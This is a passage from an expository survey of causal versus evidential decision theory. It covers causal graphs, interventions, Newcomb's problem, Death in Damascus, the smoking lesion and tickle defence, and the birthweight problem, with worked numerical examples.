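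The same example shows that an agent can influence a node that is not a descendant of her action. Decision analysts draw *influence diagrams*, in which an arrow between uncertain variables marks probabilistic relevance and need not mean causation. If the analyst leaves out the coin, the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win, so winning is not a descendant of the bet even though the bettor influences whether she wins.

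The opposite mistake is to draw an arrow from an action to something it doesn't affect. In an example from Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), genes affect both lung cancer and the health of the heart. Smoking affects the lungs, and diet is the only one of the person's decisions that affects the heart. Lung cancer is a collider between smoking and genes, so among people with lung cancer, non-smokers are more likely to have the harmful genes and may therefore have worse hearts. A diagram that leaves out the genes needs an arrow from smoking to the heart to get these probabilities right, even though smoking doesn't affect the heart.

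Heckerman and Shachter address this with a stricter kind of diagram, called *canonical form*. Every responsive variable must be a descendant of some decision, so any variable that isn't one is unresponsive. The parents of every such descendant must also determine its value exactly, which moves the uncertainty into extra nodes that no decision affects. For the smoker, one of these nodes would record which of the four states she is in.

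Newcomb's problem doesn't fit this account, although the account looks like independent support for the causal theorist's use of descendants. Heckerman and Shachter prove that any variable unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it. The contents of the opaque box correlate with the agent's choice, so by their theorem the contents would have to be responsive to it. The theorem holds only because decisions in their framework have no causes, and therefore no correlation with the state of the world, which in effect removes the arrows into the act from the start.

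If we kept the definition but dropped the theorem, we would have to ask whether the box would hold the same amount whichever act she chose. A causal theorist will say yes, and someone who thinks the predictor would have foreseen a different choice will say no. The definition gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

### Structural equations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines both theories with structural equations, which statisticians already use to study causes. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its parents and an *error term*, which stands for everything else that affects it. Leaving out the nodes for the agent's beliefs and decision theory, Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem is:

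- G := f(ε_G)
- Y := g(G, ε_Y)
- A := h(G, ε_A)
- U := xA + z(1 − Y)

G stands for the facts about the agent that the predictor uses, such as age and education. Y is 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one. The small prize is x and the large one is z. The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the left. The functions f, g and h can take any form.

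All the randomness in the model comes from the error terms, and their values determine the values of all the other variables. Sjölander therefore represents an individual agent as one setting of the error terms, and a population as a probability distribution over settings.

To intervene on the act, we delete the equation for A and replace A with the chosen value a everywhere else. The equation for Y doesn't contain A, so the forecast stays the same. The payoff becomes U(a) = xa + z(1 − Y), and U(1) − U(0) = x, so every agent in the population would gain x by taking both boxes, whatever the forecast about her. Sjölander defines a CDT agent as one who maximises her model of the average of U(a), and an EDT agent as one who maximises her model of the average of U among people who do a.

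The verdict depends on there being no arrow from A to Y, which Sjölander justifies by noting that the forecast comes before the act. The full model does have an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast, which matters when Sjölander compares how well followers of different theories do.

Structural equations can represent differences that the arrows alone do not. Stern uses a standard example from Pearl, in which a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two riflemen fire. Either shot alone would kill the prisoner, and without an order neither rifleman fires. The prisoner's death is a descendant of the first rifleman's shot. But if the court has given the order, and we delete the first rifleman's equation and set his shot to "no", the prisoner still dies because the second rifleman fires. If there was no order, setting the shot to "yes" kills the prisoner, who would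 otherwise have lived. So the death is responsive to the first rifleman's choice only if he thinks there may have been no order.

An act A might affect any of its descendants, and the equations show whether it does in a particular case. If a variable isn't a descendant of A, then A doesn't appear in its equation or in those of its ancestors, so intervening on A can't change it, whatever the values of the error terms.

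### Dependency hypotheses as causal graphs

All of this assumes that the agent knows which graph is correct. Lewis's theory allows for uncertainty by averaging over dependency hypotheses, but each of these describes in full how everything the agent cares about depends on her act. James Joyce objected that people can't think about anything so detailed, let alone give it a probability.

Stern's answer, in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), is to replace them with *causal hypotheses*. Each consists of a causal graph and a set of chances for its variables that satisfy the causal Markov condition. The formula keeps the shape of Lewis's:

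U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(do(A = a), K)

Each K is now a causal hypothesis, and V is the expected utility calculated with K's chances after surgery on K's graph. The graph may leave out anything the agent considers irrelevant, as long as it includes every common cause of two or more of its variables.

Suppose that half of all people smoke, and that 18 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers get lung cancer. A woman considers two explanations for this correlation. If a gene accounts for all of it, her risk is 10 percent whether or not she smokes. If smoking accounts for all of it, her risk is 18 percent if she smokes and 2 percent if she doesn't. She values smoking at 3 and cancer at −100.

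| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| The gene explains the correlation | 3 − 10 = −7 | −10 |
| Smoking explains the correlation | 3 − 18 = −15 | −2 |

Smoking gains her 3 under the first hypothesis and loses her 13 under the second. By Stern's formula, she should smoke only if she assigns the second hypothesis a probability below 3/16, or about 19 percent. EDT values smoking at −15 and not smoking at −2 under either hypothesis, because the correlation is the same.

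Stern argues that this formula is better than simply maximising E[U | do(A = a)] with the agent's overall probabilities. As with the two meteorologists, being unsure which hypothesis is right can make her act evidence about an event that it doesn't affect. Suppose the act has a chance of 0.2 and the event a chance of 0.4 under one hypothesis, the chances are 0.8 and 0.6 under the other, and the act and event are unconnected under both. If she finds the hypotheses equally likely, performing the act raises her probability for the event from 0.5 to 0.56.

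In Stern's formula the weights P(K) don't depend on the act, so this can't happen. A defender of the simpler formula could reasonably repair it by having the surgery also cut the link between the act and the hypotheses, but that amounts to performing the surgery within each hypothesis and averaging with fixed weights, as Stern does.

### The agent's forecast of her own act

Graph surgery doesn't change the probabilities of the action's non-descendants, but the agent must first assign those probabilities, and they can depend on what she expects herself to do. This dependence makes no difference to a causal theorist's choice in Newcomb's problem, but in other problems it changes which act looks better.

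The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death wrote one of the two cities in an appointment book, using predictions that are right 99 percent of the time. The man will die if he is in that city tomorrow, and otherwise he will live.

The graph has the same shape as the one for Newcomb's problem. The man's disposition affects both his journey and the entry in the book, and together these determine whether he survives. His journey doesn't affect the entry, but his probability for the entry depends on where he expects to go. If he thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability q, his probability that the entry is Aleppo is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

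| Probability that he goes to Aleppo | Book says Aleppo | Survival after do(Aleppo) | Survival after do(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 25% | 25.5% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 99% | 1% | 99% |

The surer the man is of going to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to someone who is sure of performing it, and neither act is ratifiable here. EDT doesn't have this instability. The man's chance of survival is 1 percent given either choice, so an evidential theorist is indifferent, and would stay in Damascus if the trip to Aleppo cost anything.

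Frank Arntzenius and Joyce reply that the man shouldn't act on his first calculation. Suppose he begins 90 percent sure that he will go to Aleppo. He works out that Damascus is better, which is evidence about what he will do, so he becomes less sure of Aleppo. He revises his probability for the book's entry and calculates again. If he keeps shifting towards whichever city looks better, in small enough steps, he settles at 50 percent, where the cities look equally good and he has no reason to shift again. If the trip to Aleppo were as bad for him as losing a tenth of the value of his life, he would settle at about 45 percent.

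For Arntzenius, this balanced state is itself the outcome of deliberation, a "mixed" decision. This fits the maxim he defends in *No Regrets* (2007), that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, because a man who had firmly decided on Aleppo would immediately wish he had decided on Damascus. Joyce holds that once the man reaches the balance, he may pick either city, because they have the same expected utility. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such cases the appeal to mixed decisions depends on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's version.

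The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that deliberation solves the problem. In his variant, Death predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what to do. Being sure of either city gives him a 40 percent chance of survival, and ending up 50 percent sure of each gives him none. It seems he should commit to one city. But neither city is ratifiable, because if he were sure of Aleppo, he would calculate a 60 percent chance of survival in Damascus.

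A defender can answer that the sister punishes a state of mind and not a journey, so the graph needs a node for his uncertainty and he needs some way to control it. That is a fair answer, but the defender then concedes that the way he deliberates can be part of the decision problem. The original case also remains uncomfortable at equilibrium, because once he has settled at 50 percent, CDT values each city as if it gave him an even chance of survival, although he knows that he has a 99 percent chance of dying. Choosing the city by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict would give him an even chance, but merely being undecided does not.

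CDT can handle Death in Damascus, but only by supplementing the graph with a separate rule for revising the agent's expectations about herself.

### Finding the action node

Graph surgery begins by finding the node for the agent's act. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that a physical agent has no obvious node for its act. In a sufficiently accurate description of the world, an act consists of activity in many neurons or transistors. We can try to draw a boundary around the part that counts as the act, but this gets difficult if, for example, a program distributes itself across several machines.

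In one experiment, a genetic algorithm was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. Instead, it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It would be hard to say where that system ended and its environment began.

Much of this objection applies to causal graphs in general. Air pressure results from the motion of many molecules, but a single node for it is adequate for predicting storms. Heckerman and Shachter describe a test that decision analysts use for such variables, which is whether a clairvoyant who saw the past, present and future could say what value the variable has. "She takes only the opaque box" passes this test, even though no single neuron produces the action. A distributed program isn't necessarily a problem either, because the do-operator can set several nodes at once.

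Soares and Fallenstein's other example is harder to answer. They imagine an agent that might overheat, where some acts take more computation than others. Suppose a machine can give a quick answer worth 7 or a better answer worth 10, but the long calculation behind the better answer produces heat that costs it 5. The graph is:

calculation → answer → payoff

calculation → heat → payoff

If the answer is the action node, heat isn't one of its descendants, so the surgery doesn't change the heat, and the better answer comes out ahead by 3. If the calculation is the action node, heat is a descendant, and the quick answer comes out ahead, 7 to 5. Soares and Fallenstein think a graph could plausibly handle such cases, but say it isn't yet obvious how to build one.

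Here the calculation is a better action node than the answer. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. The machine can't produce the better answer without the long calculation, so intervening on the answer alone would represent an action it can't take. A defender of CDT can therefore say that the action node should be something the agent can set, and that the graph should include the side effects of setting it.

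This advice doesn't always single out one node, and the choice of node can reverse what CDT recommends. In the Newcomb graph, the forecast is a descendant of the agent's disposition but not of her act. If we made the disposition the action node, the surgery would change the forecast too, and CDT would recommend taking one box. A causal theorist will object that once the agent faces the boxes, she can no longer change the disposition that the predictor studied. That seems right about a choice she makes now, but it relies on a judgement about what she controls at that moment, which she has to make before she can choose the node.

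## Whether a choice counts as an intervention

Graph surgery removes every arrow into the act, so it treats a choice as if nothing else in the graph had caused it. Real choices have causes, such as people's genes, habits and upbringing, and a predictor can use these to predict the choice. Causal theorists therefore need to explain why someone deciding what to do may ignore these causes. Ignoring them seems most reasonable in the smoking lesion problem.

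### The smoking lesion

Imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them lung cancer. (In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher raised the possibility that a genetic common cause explained the real correlation. In fact, smoking causes lung cancer.) In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 percent of people with the lesion get cancer, which is always fatal, and so do 1 percent of people without it. The agent can't find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The graph has the same shape as the one for the barometer:

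smoking ← lesion → cancer

Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and 80 percent of those with it smoke, compared with 20 percent of those without it. Then 80 percent of smokers have the lesion and 20 percent of non-smokers do.

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $207,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't smoke | $794,000 | $500,000 |

EDT would recommend abstaining even if the correlation were far weaker. The lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, so it costs her $980,000 on average, while smoking gains her $1,000. EDT therefore recommends abstaining if the probability of the lesion is more than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1 percentage points, higher given that she smokes than given that she abstains. Lesion rates of 20.2 percent among smokers and 20 percent among non-smokers would be enough.

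Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice. The agent either has the lesion or doesn't, and giving up cigarettes for better news about it seems as pointless as holding up a barometer's needle for better news about the weather. Many evidential theorists agree, and argue that EDT, correctly applied, recommends smoking.

### The tickle defence

In the 1980s Ellery Eells and Huw Price, among others, argued that the agent's other evidence removes the correlation. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a strong urge, and a person can usually tell whether she has one. The graph is then:

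lesion → urge → smoking

lesion → cancer

The back-door path from smoking to cancer now runs through the urge, so noticing the urge blocks that path. Suppose 90 percent of people with the lesion and 10 percent of people without it feel the urge. If 87.5 percent of people who feel the urge smoke, and 12.5 percent of people who don't feel it smoke, the overall smoking rates are the same as before.

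An agent who feels the urge should put the probability of the lesion at 90 percent before she decides, and it stays at 90 percent whether she smokes or not. Under EDT, smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining is worth $108,000. If she doesn't feel the urge but would still enjoy smoking, smoking is worth $893,000 and abstaining is worth $892,000. She should smoke in both cases.

The name comes from an imaginary tickle in the little finger, which someone facing Newcomb's problem feels only if the million is in the box. Such signals are rare, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, called a *metatickle*, which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the common cause, T the agent's beliefs and desires, A her act and S the state she cares about.

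1. C can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, C therefore makes no difference to the probability of A.
2. Independence works in both directions. Given T, A therefore makes no difference to the probability of C.
3. A was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C. So P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

The argument depends heavily on step 1. Eells had to assume, for example, that the common cause has no significant effect on the rule by which the agent gets from her beliefs and desires to an act. If it does, the graph needs a further arrow:

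lesion → smoking

Noticing the urge no longer blocks every path. Suppose that among people who feel the urge, 90 percent of those with the lesion smoke and 80 percent of those without it do. For an agent who feels the urge, the probability of the lesion is 91.0 percent if she smokes and 81.8 percent if she doesn't. Under EDT, abstaining is now worth about $89,000 more than smoking. Because cancer matters so much more to her than smoking does, EDT would recommend abstaining even if the rates were 90 and 89.8 percent.

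Bas van Fraassen suggested a case of this kind, in which the gene that is the common cause also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. This seems right, and it amounts to moving the action node to before the extra arrow enters. But the reply wouldn't help if the gene affected how the agent formed the intention.

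In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which discusses Ahmed's book, Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that the agent knows her own desires. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best given her beliefs and desires, and she can do this without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal them, because someone who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will. Schwarz answers that by the time she is certain she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and that before then smoking would still be bad news.

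Schwarz describes a case in which a gene causes both cancer and an overwhelming desire to smoke, so that everyone with the gene would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. The agent doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this. She slightly prefers smoking to abstaining, but strongly prefers not to get cancer. Since people with the gene always smoke, abstaining would show that she doesn't have it, so under EDT she should abstain.

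Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, and it is odd that the agent can't tell a slight preference from an overwhelming one. But much smaller gaps in self-knowledge also threaten the defence. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, it fails if her act would reveal even a tenth of a percentage point more about the lesion than her introspection already has.

### The defence in Newcomb's problem

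A predictor has to rely on something that is connected with the agent's choice. If that connection runs entirely through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then her choice tells her nothing more about the forecast. The opaque box has the same probability of being full whichever act she chooses, and EDT values taking both boxes at $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence yields a version of EDT that smokes and takes both boxes. Eells accepted this result. (Wolfgang Spohn, a causal theorist, has defended taking one box, so neither theory's name settles the answer.)

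Someone who favours EDT because it recommends one-boxing could still use the defence for the lesion. Stern points out that the agent might learn that the predictor considers both her inclination and whether she will follow through with it. A path between her choice and the forecast then stays open even after she notices the inclination. An evidential theorist can consistently smoke and take one box if she thinks that the lesion works only through an urge she can notice and that the predictor detects more than her inclinations. But she has to take both boxes whenever she thinks the predictor has only read her inclinations.

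The defence also needs an account of how the agent comes to know herself. Jeffrey held that she acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, when her act gives her no further evidence. Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation may never reach that point. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Skyrms assumed that she becomes more confident of whichever act currently has the higher expected utility, and that the correlation between her act and the box's contents fades as she becomes certain of either act.

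Suppose she begins undecided, with a 90 percent probability that the box is full if she takes one box and a 10 percent probability if she takes both. One-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so she moves towards one-boxing. As she does, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks until, at 0.1 percentage points, the acts have equal value and she stops. She is then nearly sure that she will take one box, but Skyrms writes that she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

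Huttegger asks why she should stop thinking at that point. A slight correlation remains, so she might learn something from further reflection. In place of Skyrms's second assumption, he assumes that she keeps examining her attitudes until the correlation disappears, even if the acts look equally good along the way. Once the gap is below 0.1 percentage points, two-boxing looks better, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

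This repair is plausible for a careful deliberator with unlimited time. But it assumes that reflection will remove the correlation, and an agent will deny that if she thinks the predictor knows more than she can discover by introspection. Huttegger himself restricts the repair to agents who expect to be fully effective, which excludes cases like van Fraassen's. Khan also finds that it doesn't extend smoothly to Death in Damascus. Deliberation in Newcomb's problem ends with two-boxing however the correlation fades, but in a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing has a slight disadvantage, the result depends on how it fades. Matching the causal theorist's answer there requires further, questionable assumptions.

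### Conditioning on an intervention

The tickle defence looks for evidence that screens off the act from its causes. Another way to reconcile the theories is to separate the decision from those causes at the start. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of the debate is misplaced. Both camps can choose the option with the highest conditional expected utility, as Jeffrey's rule requires. They differ because an evidential theorist conditions on an act, while a causal theorist conditions on an intervention that brings the act about. In Newcomb's problem the intervention gets a node of its own:

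intervention → act ← disposition → forecast → box

act → payoff ← box

The intervention has no causes in the graph, affects other variables only through the act, and can set the act to any value. Stern reconstructs the argument that conditioning on it gives the causal theorist's answer. In terms of paths, it goes like this:

1. Every path from the intervention leads first to the act.
2. A path that only follows arrows forward from there reaches only effects of the act. To reach anything else, such as the forecast, the path must at some point turn and go against an arrow.
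3. The node where it first turns is a collider, and it is either the act or one of the act's effects. In the graph above, a path to the box can turn at the act or at the payoff.
4. If the agent hasn't observed the act or any of its effects, these colliders block every such path.
5. By the causal Markov condition, the intervention is then independent of everything the act doesn't affect.

Conditioning on an intervention therefore gives the same values as graph surgery, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. The agent's knowledge of what she has done does not unblock the path through the act, because an intervention fixes the act whatever her disposition is. If she knows that the act came about in this way, she can infer nothing about her disposition from it.

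On this view, the camps agree about what makes a choice rational but disagree about how choices come about. That would be an advance, because they could investigate whether people's decisions are independent of the things that predictors and genes affect. But the causal theorist's advice would then depend on the answer.

### Predictable agents

An agent facing Newcomb's problem has good evidence that she isn't intervening. If everyone's decisions were independent of the dispositions the predictor studied, the predictor would do no better than chance. But she knows the predictor is usually right, and she has no reason to think she is an exception.

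According to Stern, two-boxers can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should admit that she probably isn't making a genuine choice, but decide what to do on the assumption that she is.

The retort is consistent, but it requires her to plan for a situation she has every reason to think she isn't in. It also relies on a strict definition of choice. Michael Dummett argued that someone wavering between one box and two still has a choice to make, even if the psychologist who filled the boxes already knows what she will choose, because the psychologist's knowledge doesn't help her decide which to take.

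Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no intervention for the agent to condition on. Her disposition might fully determine what she does, and the predictor might make mistakes only because its evidence about her is imperfect. Her act then has no independent cause that could serve as the intervention. A robot might be in this position whenever it acts, yet it still faces decisions. Many people study decision theory because they want to program such machines.

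A defender can reply that graph surgery is only a way of working out what would happen, and doesn't require an actual event that could break the link. This answers Schwarz if the aim is to defend CDT, but not if the aim is to defend the proposal that both camps use Jeffrey's rule. As Stern notes, Pearl's P(y | do(x)) looks like a conditional probability but isn't one, so a theorist who relies on it is using a different rule from Jeffrey's.

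Even where interventions exist, they may be the wrong kind to guide a decision. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. Such a fluctuation is independent of her disposition and fixes what she does, so it meets the technical definition of an intervention. But she has no control over it, and what she should expect if her muscles twitch is irrelevant to what she should decide.

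The natural response, counting only the agent's own decisions as interventions, doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, as Schwarz explains in a later post, *IDT again*. The agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides, so her decision can hardly be an independent cause of her act.

### Uncertainty about the chances

Suppose, though, that she is sure she is intervening. As with the two meteorologists, uncertainty about the chances can still create a correlation. Schwarz gives an example in which she is evenly divided between two hypotheses. In the smoking case, they could be:

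| | Chance that she intervenes to smoke | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under each hypothesis the intervention and cancer are independent, as the Markov condition requires. Before deciding, she gives cancer a probability of 50 percent. If she intervenes to smoke, hypothesis 1 becomes 90 percent likely, and the probability of cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. If she intervenes to abstain, it falls to 18 percent. If she followed Jeffrey's rule she would abstain, even though she is certain that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that nothing in the graph causes her to smoke.

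This undermines step 5 of the argument, which applies the Markov condition to the agent's own probabilities. Stern's formula in *Interventionist decision theory* avoids the problem because its weights are fixed, but it is closer to Lewis's formula than to Jeffrey's, so causal and evidential decision theorists would again be using different rules.

Schwarz at first thought that fixed weights made interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two causal hypotheses. With ordinary conditioning, taking both boxes would then be worth $1,000 more than taking one under each hypothesis.

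Schwarz withdrew the suggestion after talking to Stern. Standard causal models don't allow an arrow that makes no difference to any probability, and the arrow from the forecast to the box makes no difference if the box is certain to be full. The agent would therefore have to use a single hypothesis that includes the predictor's known success rate. The result would again depend on whether her decision is an intervention. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's formula may recommend acting on a mere correlation.

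A causal theorist can avoid this conclusion by not requiring every dependency hypothesis to be a standard causal model. Lewis requires a dependency hypothesis only to specify what each act would yield, and "the box is full" does that. But the theorist then relies on a prior judgement about what depends on the act, and loses some of the precision that the graphs were supposed to provide.

### Agents who are unsure whether they are intervening

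An agent might reasonably be unsure whether her choice is an intervention or an effect of other things in the graph. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that a general theory should cover such agents too. The obvious method is to calculate the value of each act with and without surgery, then average the two values, weighted by how confident she is that she is intervening.

In Newcomb's problem, if the agent isn't intervening and the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $899,000 more than two-boxing. If she is intervening, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. So she should take both boxes only if she is more than 899/900 (about 99.9 percent) sure that she is intervening.

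Stern rejects this average because an agent can be independent of some causes of an act and not of others. Moriah is thinking of making her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, and a weird obsession with Halloween makes children more likely both to have yellowish skin and to suffer ostracism at school:

skin ← iron deficiency → fatigue

skin ← obsession → ostracism

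Moriah knows that iron deficiency does not influence her decision to dye her skin, but the obsession might. Suppose 40 percent of people with yellowish skin have fatigue, compared with 10 percent of others, and she is 50 percent sure that she is intervening. The simple average would make dyeing her skin seem to raise her risk of fatigue by 15 percentage points, which is absurd.

Stern's solution is to give the agent's intention its own node and to consider different hypotheses about what causes it:

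U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(I = a, K)

The formula keeps the fixed weights P(K), but within each causal hypothesis K it conditions on the intention to do a, written I = a, without performing surgery on the graph. If nothing in K's graph causes the intention, the intention is an intervention. If K has an arrow from the obsession to the intention, Moriah's intention to dye her skin is evidence of ostracism but not of fatigue. She should therefore ignore fatigue and give some weight to ostracism.

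This handles Moriah well, but gives an unpopular answer in the smoking lesion. Suppose the agent thinks the lesion may influence her intention. If it does, the probabilities are those in the first table, and smoking is worth $587,000 less than abstaining. If her intention is independent of the lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 more. By Stern's formula, she should smoke only if she is more than 99.8 percent sure that it is independent, and few people could be that sure about the causes of their own intentions.

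Stern accepts this, and thinks philosophers find smoking obviously right because they assume by default that they are intervening. He compares the smoking case with one that Andy Egan published in 2007, in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks she probably isn't one, but believes that only a psychopath would press it, and she would rather live alongside psychopaths than die with them. Graph surgery implies that she should press if she is sufficiently confident that she isn't a psychopath, but most philosophers think she shouldn't. Stern's formula also implies that she shouldn't, if she is certain that psychopathy would be the cause of an intention to press.

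Stern suggests that people react differently to the button and lesion cases because the agent has to consider different things. In the button case, even if she assumes that she is intervening, she has to ask how likely she is to be a psychopath, which draws her attention to what her choice would reveal. In the lesion case, she doesn't need to ask how likely she is to have the lesion, because she would gain the same $1,000 either way. This may explain the reactions, but a causal theorist can explain the reaction to the lesion case equally well by saying that people see that smoking does no harm.

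### Equal chances for every option

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern returns to Glymour and Meek's original proposal and asks what would make it work. Schwarz's example succeeds because the hypotheses assign different chances to the agent's smoking, so her choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. If they all assigned her choice the same chance, it would not be evidence for any of them over the others.

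Stern proves that this is enough in general. If two events are independent under every hypothesis, and every hypothesis gives one of them the same chance c, they remain independent however the agent divides her confidence among the hypotheses. In Schwarz's example, suppose both hypotheses gave smoking a chance of 0.5. After she intervened to smoke, each hypothesis would still have a probability of 0.5, and the probability of cancer would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as before.

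Stern considers two requirements that would guarantee this. Under *Chance Transparency*, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of her chance of taking each option. Some philosophers of action think that people know their own intentions without observing themselves, which might support this requirement. Under *Chance Indifference*, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, which is one half when there are two options.

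Someone who assumes that genuine choices are interventions, and accepts either requirement, can use Jeffrey's rule and reach the causal theorist's conclusions in ordinary cases. Chance Transparency is less demanding, but it doesn't help when the agent has evidence about something her choice affects. Chance Indifference does help in that case, because such evidence would usually make one option more likely than another, and the choice would then no longer count as genuine.

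Chance Indifference excludes many ordinary decisions, because people usually come to decisions with inclinations from their upbringing, genes and personality. If a smoker of twenty years has a 95 percent chance of lighting her next cigarette, it implies that she isn't making a genuine choice about it and that the norms of rational choice don't apply to her. The same is true of anyone whose choice a Newcomb predictor can forecast reliably. The requirement also depends on how we list the options. If we split "take both boxes" into two options, one for each hand the chooser might use first, the required chance of one-boxing falls from a half to a third, although nothing important about the situation has changed.

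Stern doesn't claim that Chance Indifference is true, and grants that critics may call it naive and probably false. If they are right, he suggests, it could be the start of a new argument against the causal theorist's recommendations. Such an argument would be a problem for causal theorists who follow Glymour and Meek in using Jeffrey's rule. Lewis's formula recommends taking both boxes without assuming anything about the chances of the agent's choice, but using it means rejecting the evidential theorist's rule, which Glymour and Meek had hoped both sides could share.

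## Deciding with evidence that depends on the choice

An agent who is certain that her choice is an intervention can still act for the sake of good news if she already knows something about the results of that choice. Philosophers call such knowledge *exotic evidence* because getting it would normally take an oracle, a crystal ball or a time machine.

### The birthweight problem

In an example from Stern, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause low birth weight, and so can a much more dangerous genetic condition. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she start smoking?

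The example draws on a real statistical puzzle. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the rest, because the low weight of the rest more often has a graver cause. The graph is

smoking → low weight ← genetic condition

A causal theorist should tell her not to smoke, since smoking can't change the baby's genes. But graph surgery alone doesn't give this answer. In a simple model with invented numbers, the condition has a probability of 10 percent, and before the oracle speaks, the woman thinks she is 50 percent likely to smoke. Smoking and the condition each make the baby underweight, and nothing else does. The condition would lower her utility by 100 units, and smoking would lower it by 1. She doesn't care about the baby's weight in itself.

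She can combine the oracle's news with her supposed act in two orders. If she intervenes first, she supposes an act and then conditions on the low weight. If she refrains, the baby can be underweight only because of the condition, so the probability of the condition is 100 percent. If she smokes, the baby would be underweight anyway, so the low weight is no evidence about its genes and the probability stays at 10 percent.

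If she updates first, she conditions on the low weight before supposing anything about her act. The prior probability of an underweight baby is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the probability of the condition rises to 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18 percent. The condition isn't a descendant of smoking, so the surgery doesn't change this probability.

| | Condition if she smokes | Condition if she refrains | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
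|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene, then update | 10% | 100% | −11 | −100 |
| Update, then intervene | 18% | 18% | −19.2 | −18.2 |

The order of intervening and updating matters because the baby's weight is a collider between smoking and the condition, so learning the weight opens the path between them. Surgery on the act removes only the arrows into it, so it doesn't remove this path, which starts with an arrow out of the act. If she intervenes first, the low weight is therefore different evidence about the condition under each act, and smoking looks protective. If she updates first, she uses the low weight to set the probability of the condition, then keeps that probability for both acts.

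The 18 percent depends on what she expected to do. If she had thought she was only 1 percent likely to smoke, the news would have raised the probability of the condition to 92 percent. She would then have had good reason to fear the condition, but that still would not have been a reason to smoke.

If she updates first, she has to recompute the baby's weight when she supposes that she refrains, because weight is a descendant of smoking in the causal graph. She then gets an 82 percent chance of a normal weight, even though the oracle has told her that the baby will be underweight. Much of the dispute about exotic evidence is about whether she may set aside something she knows in this way.

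The two orders give the same result with ordinary evidence. Gallow shows in *Decision and foreknowledge* that this holds whenever the evidence concerns only variables that aren't descendants of the act.

### Crystal balls and time machines

Standard causal decision theory updates first. In 2016 Christopher Hitchcock proposed that an agent with news from the future should intervene first. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, shows the appeal of this with a woman who would enjoy smoking but would hate to get lung cancer. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs:

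smoking → black lungs → cancer

An oracle tells a woman deciding whether to smoke that her lungs will blacken. If she intervenes first and then conditions on black lungs, smoking makes no further difference to her risk of cancer, so she may as well enjoy it. If she conditions first and then intervenes, she concludes that she should abstain, because she supposes that this might keep her lungs healthy.

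Stern thinks the agent should clearly smoke, since her lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow answers that the agent knows her lungs will blacken, but not that they would blacken whatever she did. If hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs, the oracle probably foresaw her smoking. A friend who watched her smoke and die of cancer would correctly think that abstaining would have saved her. It also seems right, as Gallow adds, that she should begin to doubt the prophecy if she found herself abstaining. And if something else would very probably have blackened her lungs anyway, updating first already accounts for that.

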